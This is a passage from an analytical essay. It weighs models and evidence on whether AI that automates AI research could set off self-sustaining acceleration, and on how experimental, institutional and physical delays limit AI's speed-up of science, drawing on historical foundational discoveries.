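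Their basic graph has two loops. Past progress affects the next improvement directly, usually by making it harder to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements. Suppose the direct loop has an elasticity of 0.4. Suppose also that one percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and that one percent more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.4 percent. The loop through capability is then worth 0.8 and the total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of data halves the effect of efficiency on capability, the total falls to 0.8 and the acceleration ends. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

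For the real calculation, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the returns to research effort at about one, meaning that doubling the effort roughly doubles efficiency. They also estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the next doubling to arrive as quickly, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points, so research productivity must rise by about 15 percent with each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

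Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

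The gap between 9 and 15 percent is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold for training at the largest scale to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. With the same formula, the lower estimate gives a threshold of about 18 percent and the higher one a threshold of about 7 percent. At 7 percent, acceleration would already have begun. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and if productivity had doubled over the last four, the recent figure would be about 19 percent a point.

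Other adjustments go the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to the work of engineers. They cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model and computing power was much of the rest. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. On balance, the evidence is against self-sustaining acceleration so far, but it is too weak to predict much about next year.

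### More tasks and cheaper work

Tadepalli objects that the Jones model treats researchers as interchangeable. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

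If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the weak-link model of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. How strongly they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, every input is essential. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, even with unlimited computing power, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, and AI that can do 90 percent of them could raise it at most about 370-fold.

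If capability alone improves, AI can take on more kinds of tasks, but the number of AI researchers stays the same. A company then spreads its fixed computing power over more tasks and soon has too little for each.

Tadepalli turns each condition into a measure of returns that has to exceed one:

- For efficiency, he compares a gain of about 2.5-fold a year in AI's efficiency at fixed tasks with growth of about 2.4-fold a year in the staff of leading laboratories. The returns come out at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.
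- For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The returns come out at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

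Both central estimates are above one, but both intervals extend below it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and progress accelerated in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Only capability improved fast enough in 37 percent of the simulations, and only efficiency did in 7 percent.

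The result depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it accelerated in 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of these gains differ by a factor of ten.

The capability estimate seems weaker than its high central value suggests. It uses METR's 96 tasks to represent all AI research and measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it. It assumes that an AI system that can manage a task of a given length can manage every shorter one. But choosing a good question may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a month of programming.

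Tadepalli also lists several limitations of the model. Its growth rates come from different periods. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect this ability to drive an explosion. It assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

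### Whether experiments limit the pace

Researchers in AI test most ideas by training models, and the computing power this takes is called experimental compute. If every new idea needs an experiment, a company that added a million automated researchers without adding chips would have a very long queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher might choose more promising ideas, or learn from a small test what others learn from a large one. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above one, progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, the chips cap research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if it would also accelerate with a fixed number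 of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by shifting heavily from staff to chips, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

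Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need to run experiments at close to the size of the best current models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Those experiments become more expensive as the models grow. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of additional thinking can replace an experiment.

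The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for research compute, a third of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10 percent of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. If the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the estimates don't change, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the error could badly distort them, especially the version based on large experiments. This question will probably stay open until companies publish how they divide their computing power.

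### Feedback between industries

A shortage of chips is less of an obstacle if AI also helps to design, make and pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

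Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1 percent advance in either AI software or chip design raises that field's own yearly improvement by 0.7 percent (an elasticity of 0.7) and the other's by 0.4 percent. If only one field advances, its growth slows, because 0.7 is less than one. If both advance by 1 percent, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1 percent, and both accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds the same effect among organisations. If they share their improvements, the industry can accelerate even when no single organisation could.

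In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. The "singularity" is again a point where the equations go to infinity, so the six-year figure is more useful as a sign of how strong the combined feedback loops could be than as a forecast.

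This is also an easier test than the one for self-sustaining acceleration, because the number of chips can grow. The 2025 note by Davidson and colleagues gives very rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: 50 percent for software, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for robots building more chip factories. But the more powerful loops are likely to be slower. A company can copy new software in minutes, while a chip factory needs construction, machinery and electricity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

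### The laboratories' own figures

The models need to know how much total research effort increases when AI becomes slightly more capable. AI companies publish figures on related questions:

- Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Its 2025 models did so 50 percent of the time.
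- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that goes to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues collect these figures, which are hard to compare. More lines of code may not mean more research. OpenAI's 100-fold rise measures an input, and the company did not publish the starting share, which may have been tiny. METR, which is not an AI company, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

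Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by the time staff spend on them, and rated how far AI has automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result.

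Even taken at face value, 26 percent is a modest share in Tadepalli's model. If AI could do that share of tasks without help and people had to do the rest, research output would be at most about 2.2 times what people would produce alone. The speed of the change matters more, because a few more six-month periods like that one would bring the share to a range where this maximum rises steeply.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim is about the length of tasks AI can do, and doesn't establish that OpenAI's research as a whole moves faster, let alone that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

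Apart from METR's survey, all these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest better measurements. Ideally, a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much faster they would move with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

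### Narrow and broad capabilities

All these models concern progress in AI, and an acceleration there could stay confined to that field. Cunningham and colleagues' graph separates the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs for useful work elsewhere. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow capability.

They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest where it can easily check its own answers. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster, for example, and can verify many mathematical proofs. They imagine AI solving long-standing puzzles in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while progress stays slow in fields where answers are harder to check. Some of these results could be foundational advances, but only in fields where checking is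 easy.

The same unevenness would end the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect in AI research. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls by only about half, because the other process still uses as much as before. Some processes also have little room to improve. If software already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

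Progress on narrow tasks might still help other areas of research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks could find a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help in sciences where data are scarce and experiments expensive. So far there is little direct evidence of how gains in AI capability affect even the ordinary economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

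## Research steps that AI may not speed up

Some research steps take the same time however capable the person or program in charge of them is. How much they limit a project's speedup depends on their share of its total time. Suppose that thinking (reading, planning, coding and analysis) takes up seven months of a ten-month project, and that AI makes it 100 times faster. The thinking then takes about two days, but the other three months remain, so the whole project is about 3.3 times faster. Making the thinking instant would save only another two days.

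Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the time that speeds up, and s is the factor by which it does so, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

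People who disagree about AI in science often assume different things about how much of the research time AI can shorten. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a biomedical project. Doing them 100 times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5 percent. Amodei's forecast of a roughly tenfold speed-up in biology requires that the steps AI can't shorten take at most a tenth of the time.

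The law describes a single project whose steps are done in sequence. Scientists who spend less time on analysis could also start more projects, so a field might produce several times as many results even if each one takes nearly as long as before. This works well for independent problems if there is enough laboratory space, but it helps much less when each experiment depends on the outcome of the previous one.

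### Weak links in the economy

Economists get a similar result for whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies most of the estimates in the previous section, and Christopher Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks, all of them essential. Total output Y depends on the output Y_i of each task:

Y = (sum of Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

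Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, each with an output of 2, total output is 1. If a machine then makes one task infinitely productive, total output rises only to 2, because the other task limits it.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much an economy gains when some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). When σ is 0.5, this formula gives the values in the last column of the table above.

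Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. In slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that unlimited software would make people just 2 percent richer, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent. They do the same calculation for everything people do at a computer, which they treat as half of all paid work and a third of output. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to more than three times its present level at 0.75.

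The 2 percent covers only the work that software does today, so it is not a forecast of what AI programmers will add to the economy. If better software took over work that people now do, or helped to find new ideas, those gains would be in addition to the 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines taking over more tasks. In their model, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in US private business between 1950 and 2023 disappears if the set of automated tasks stays as it was in 1950, while machines and people keep improving at their historical rates. This is because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at any given task, so the economy benefits when a task passes from people to machines. If no more tasks are automated, machines keep improving only at tasks that no longer limit growth.

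The weakest part of this estimate is the data on automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did at different dates, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which might leave little of the result. The 87 percent also falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1.

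### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for it, and new ideas make machines better, so machines take over more tasks in both factories and laboratories. Output rises, which increases the money for research. But ideas also get harder to find, and people improve slowly at the tasks they still do, both of which work against this loop.

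They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people at a task | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
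| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Result | Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend | Infinite income around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

As with the product in the previous section, growth explodes when the strength of the loop exceeds one. In the first future, the loop's strength is just below one. In the second, it is about twice that threshold, yet incomes still take about 40 years to become infinite. Weak links slow growth both by weakening the loop and by holding back output until machines can do the last tasks that need people.

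These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which states that its numbers may change. Jones's slides from May show faster growth in the second future, reaching 13 percent by 2040. I would not put much weight on the dates anyway, because the simulation of that future begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the rate the United States has had for 150 years.

In the slow scenario, economic growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines eventually do every task or people permanently keep 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to a low rate in the second. Economic data from the coming decades therefore could not show which path the world is on.

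Jones's essay with the same title as his talk (2026) applies the idea to research. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Objections to a fixed list of tasks

The main objection is that people work hardest on whatever holds them back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottleneck. For example, the cost of reading a genome has dropped by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades.

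Coey was responding to an earlier version of the paper, but the March version still has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number would grow with investment, and doubts that parameters fitted to the past 40 years or more will still hold once AI arrives. For instance, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow more slowly than before. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and doesn't offer an alternative.

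A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects faster automation. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger argues that once people are no longer the weak link, it no longer matters how strongly human tasks hold back output.

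That conclusion follows if the robots arrive, but the evidence that they will is weaker. Bayesian Investor relies largely on METR's time horizons, which measure tasks done on a computer, and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same trend. Research also has weak links other than human labour. For example, a robot as skilled as the best technician would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

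Scientific tasks can also disappear. Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of tasks is fixed. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But a biologist who needs the shape of a protein can now often use AlphaFold's prediction instead of determining it by experiment.

### The return to intelligence in a laboratory

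*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a model of this kind for a single laboratory or field with a fixed budget. The model's "machines" include AI, microscopes and particle accelerators. In the model, how much AI helps depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

In this model, the short-run benefit of slightly better machines is proportional to their share of research spending. If machines take 20 percent of a laboratory's budget, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 0.2 percent. As machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less on the tasks they do, so their share of spending falls and each further improvement helps less. A laboratory gains more by getting machines to do new tasks than by making them much better at the tasks they already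 do.

In the model, with an elasticity of 0.3, machines that did half of all research tasks infinitely well could make research at most about 2.7 times as fast as people alone, and machines that did 90 percent could make it at most about 27 times as fast. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370 times. These limits are higher than in the software example partly because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks. They depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists have estimated mainly for the production of ordinary goods.

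### Four stages of discovery

Research tasks differ in kind as well as in number. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide discovery into four stages and use the search for a drug as their example:

1. Generating a question: a protein malfunctions, and no known molecule binds to it.
2. Generating an idea: existing knowledge suggests a family of small molecules that might.
3. Generating a design: the team picks specific molecules from that family.
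4. Testing: the team checks in the laboratory whether they bind.

So far, AI seems to help most with design, where there are too many possibilities for a person to survey and plenty of data to learn from. It can also help with the first stage. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) on how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. A defendant's appearance predicts the decision well, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm found the pattern and altered mug shots step by step to make release more likely. People then had to compare the pairs of pictures and name the differences to turn the pattern into a hypothesis. One difference was how well-groomed the defendants looked, which is unsurprising. The other was how full their faces were, which a person would probably not have noticed in a large set of real photographs.

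Agrawal and colleagues write the productivity of science as the product of the productivities of the four stages, so if AI doubles the productivity of the first three and leaves testing unchanged, science becomes eight times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, if each stage initially takes a quarter of the time and the first three become twice as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.6 times as fast.

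AI can speed up a search by picking better candidates to test, even if each test takes as long as before. Suppose a laboratory runs one six-month test at a time, and 5 percent of candidates work. On average, it needs 20 tests, or ten years, to find one that does. If AI picks candidates that work 20 percent of the time, the average falls to five tests, or two and a half years. Even if AI always picked a candidate that works, the laboratory would still need six months to test it.

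Some early evidence suggests that AI picks better candidates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports a trial by Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two drugs himself, and the company's AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his worked and two of the agent's did. But chance alone would put both effective drugs among the agent's three 30 percent of the time. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay proposes a better check, which is to test a few candidates the AI ranked low alongside those it ranked high, over many screens, and compare how often each group succeeds.

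### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, though far more optimistic than Blekhman, agrees that intelligence alone is not enough. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
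- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- Constraints from people, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and reluctance to change habits.
- The laws of physics, which nobody can get around.

He expects most of these to limit AI at first, but he thinks it will eventually find ways around all but the last. It might develop experiments on cells that replace experiments on live animals, help to build a larger accelerator, or make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary. He also objects to treating AI as a tool for data analysis. The AI he has in mind would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people or robots to carry them out.

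His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on a guess that about one major discovery a year, often a new method of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, could have been made earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

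Amodei's argument is important because these discoveries are the closest to foundational advances, but the evidence does not fully support his conclusion. The same few people may make discovery after discovery because early success brings them money, equipment and good students. A discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may also have had many equally plausible alternatives at the time that only experiments could have ruled out.

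### Testing as the new bottleneck

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, the time and money needed to test them matter more. Google DeepMind describes AI agents as "conjecture machines" and says that in most fields the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening. An agent can suggest a gene that might reverse the ageing of cells, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Many scientists already struggle to get time at the facilities they need. Google DeepMind sells its agents as a way to speed up science, so it has little reason to exaggerate this limit, although it has an interest in public money for laboratories to test the agents' proposals.

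Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. If mathematicians have to understand a proof before they can build on it, their reading speed becomes the next limit on progress.

In other fields, simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve, for example, generates many solutions to a problem, scores them by computer and builds on the best. For a new catalyst, though, chemists still have to make and measure the highest-scoring candidates. Simulation is also limited for foundational advances because it calculates what follows from the laws and data put into it. It can reveal consequences nobody had noticed, but it can't show that nature departs from those laws.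 Physicists found the disagreement between measurements of the gravitational constant, for instance, only because they kept measuring it.

Robotic laboratories address the bottleneck directly by running many experiments in parallel. If a cell culture takes a week, a robotic laboratory with room for a thousand cultures can run a thousand experiments a week. But a problem that takes ten rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, still takes ten weeks. Robots therefore help most when scientists can list the possibilities in advance. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in such laboratories, says that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them.

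According to Blekhman, the San Francisco start-up Capable announced in 2026 that its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman counts only one of the platform's six parts, drug design, as AI in the relevant sense. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The 24 hours is the company's own figure and refers only to a first set of data, which is far from showing that a drug works in patients.

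Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the reorganised laboratory, not the AI, but the two probably depend on each other. A laboratory that delivers results within a day is much more useful if AI can design the next molecule overnight.

Laboratories also change experiments to suit what they have. The same comment under Blekhman's essay describes a test suggested by Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. According to the comment, Robin suggested one set of materials, but the researchers used beads and a standard cell line because these were quicker to get. Such substitutions save time, but they may make the test a poorer guide to what happens in the eye.

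### How long the steps take

The table below gives typical times for steps in biomedical research, plus one case from physics. The figures for grants, approvals, mouse breeding and peer review come from Blekhman, and those for cells, animals and people come from Amodei. These figures are estimates by people who know the work, not averages over many projects.

| Step | Time | Main cause of the delay | What money can do |
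|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a grant | 12 to 18 months from application to award | Institutional | A rich company can skip it; a funder can decide faster |
| Ethics, safety and data approvals | Many months | Institutional | Pay for more staff and prepare approvals in advance |
| Growing bacteria or other cells | Days to weeks | Physical | Grow more at once, but no faster |
| Breeding mice with the right genes | Many months | Physical | Keep colonies ready before anyone needs them |
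| Experiments on animals | Months or more | Physical | Run more at once |
| Trials on people | Years, or decades for long-term effects | Both | Recruit at more sites, but not shorten the follow-up |
| Repeating a precision measurement of G | About ten years | Mostly physical | Pay for more staff and equipment |
| Peer review | Months to find reviewers; revisions can take years | Institutional | Pay reviewers or editors |

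Adding these times together would overstate the total delay, because a research group can continue its other projects while it waits for a grant, and peer review usually starts after the researchers already know their result. Faster review would spread knowledge sooner, but it would not shorten the experiment. The physical delays matter most when no other work can continue until the result is known.

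Clinical trials combine both kinds of delay. Finding enough participants can take years, especially for rare conditions, and more hospitals or better records could shorten that. But testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. That is conceivable for finding a molecule, but getting a drug to the point where doctors can prescribe it that quickly would require a different way of showing that drugs are safe and effective.

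The delay in measuring G is harder to classify. Schlamminger's team had an existing design to copy, but much of the difficulty in such work is finding small disturbances. AI might suggest where to look, but someone has to check each suggestion on the instrument.

Institutional delays, such as a year's wait for a grant decision, are in principle the easiest to remove because they have no physical cause. Blekhman argues that funding a proposal within four weeks, or reviewing and publishing a paper within two weeks, would do more for science than analysing data ten times faster. Money alone may not achieve this, because universities and funders also have to change their rules, some of which protect patients and animals.

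AI may even slow some of these steps down. According to Google DeepMind, scientists are using AI to write more and more papers and grant applications, and good writing no longer helps reviewers tell strong proposals from weak ones. The UK's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants, which takes more time from the scientists who interview them.

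## How foundational advances have happened in the past

Slow experiments and slow institutions also delayed past foundational advances. Such advances also have to wait for somebody to think of a new concept and for other scientists to accept it, delays that routine research mostly avoids. The table breaks six famous advances down into these delays. The dates are standard milestones, but where one delay ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement, and some of the delays overlapped.

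| Advance | Data or instruments | Concept | Acceptance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory | 41 years, from Kirchhoff's question about heat radiation (1859) to precise measurements (1900) | 25 years, from Planck's quantum (1900) to quantum mechanics (1925) | 18 years for Einstein's light quanta (1905–1923), a few for quantum mechanics | 22 years, to the transistor (1947) |
| General relativity | None: astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit was slightly off | 56 years, to Einstein's equations (1915) | 4 years, to the eclipse measurements (1919) | 63 years, to the first GPS satellites (1978) |
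| Plate tectonics | 51 years, from Wegener's drifting continents (1912) to the reading of magnetic stripes on the sea floor (1963) | Almost none | 5 years, to about 1968 | A few years, in studies of earthquake risk |
| Structure of DNA | 8 years, from evidence that DNA carries heredity (1944) to clear X-ray images (1952) | 1 year | 5 years, to an experiment on how DNA copies itself (1958) | 29 years, to insulin from engineered bacteria (1982) |
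| Gravitational waves | 58 years, from broad agreement that they carry energy (1957) to detection (2015) | 1 year after general relativity | 41 years (1916–1957) | None: astronomers used the detectors at once |
| mRNA vaccines | 13 years, to an approved drug that uses fatty particles to carry RNA into cells (2018) | 15 years, from the first tests in mice (1990) to a way of calming the immune reaction (2005) | Overlapped with the other waits | 2 years, to the Covid vaccines (2020) |

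General relativity is the best example for the view that faster reasoning would speed up foundational science. But cpwalker points out in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that the data on Mercury fitted a hidden planet as well as they fitted curved spacetime. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had successfully predicted Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in another planet's orbit, so he proposed a hidden planet again. A faster thinker with the same preferences would just have calculated the nonexistent planet's orbit sooner. Einstein worked on the problem for eight years, from 1907. He needed a friend, Marcel Grossmann, to point him to the geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, and he then spent more than two years on the wrong equations. AI could plausibly have shortened both delays.

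The dispute over whether gravitational waves were real was purely theoretical, and in 1936 Einstein briefly concluded that they were not. Better reasoning could have settled the dispute decades earlier. It probably would not have brought the first detection forward by nearly as much, because the detectors needed lasers, which did not exist until 1960, and had to register length changes of about a thousandth of a proton's width.

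Smith's examples showed that faster reasoning could have saved less than a year on DNA and only part of the 25 years on quantum theory. Researchers designed the Covid vaccines within days of getting the virus's genome, but manufacturing and trials took most of the following eleven months.

The waits for data or instruments total 171 years, and the waits for a concept total 98. These totals depend on how each wait is dated and classified. If the wait for general relativity is counted from 1907, when Einstein began, the total for concepts falls to 50 years. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that American geologists rejected drifting continents largely because the theory clashed with their ideas of good method. If she is right, much of the 51 years for plate tectonics was a wait for acceptance.

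### Normal science and paradigm change

The best-known account of foundational advances is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn called the shared concepts, methods and model solutions of a field its paradigm. Most research is "normal science", which solves puzzles within the paradigm and does not try to test it. When a result doesn't fit, scientists usually blame the instrument or the person who used it. If such results accumulate at important points, the field enters a crisis, and scientists begin to take rival ideas seriously. One of these may become the new paradigm, which changes the questions scientists ask as well as their answers.

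Kuhn thought that normal science makes revolutions possible, because only a detailed paradigm gives predictions precise enough to fail noticeably. Nobody could have seen that Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions without decades of routine calculation. If he was right, AI that speeds up normal science should also turn up anomalies faster, which could bring foundational advances sooner. But most anomalies turn out to be mistakes, and somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

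Kuhn's account fits some cases better than others. Physics around 1900 and geology in the 1960s look roughly like his pattern. The discovery of DNA's structure changed biology without a crisis and without overthrowing much. Gravitational-wave detectors gave astronomers a new method while confirming the existing theory. A new instrument can therefore be enough to give a field new foundations.

### Simultaneous discovery and the number of researchers

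Researchers often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They argued that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists, because there are always enough able people to make them.

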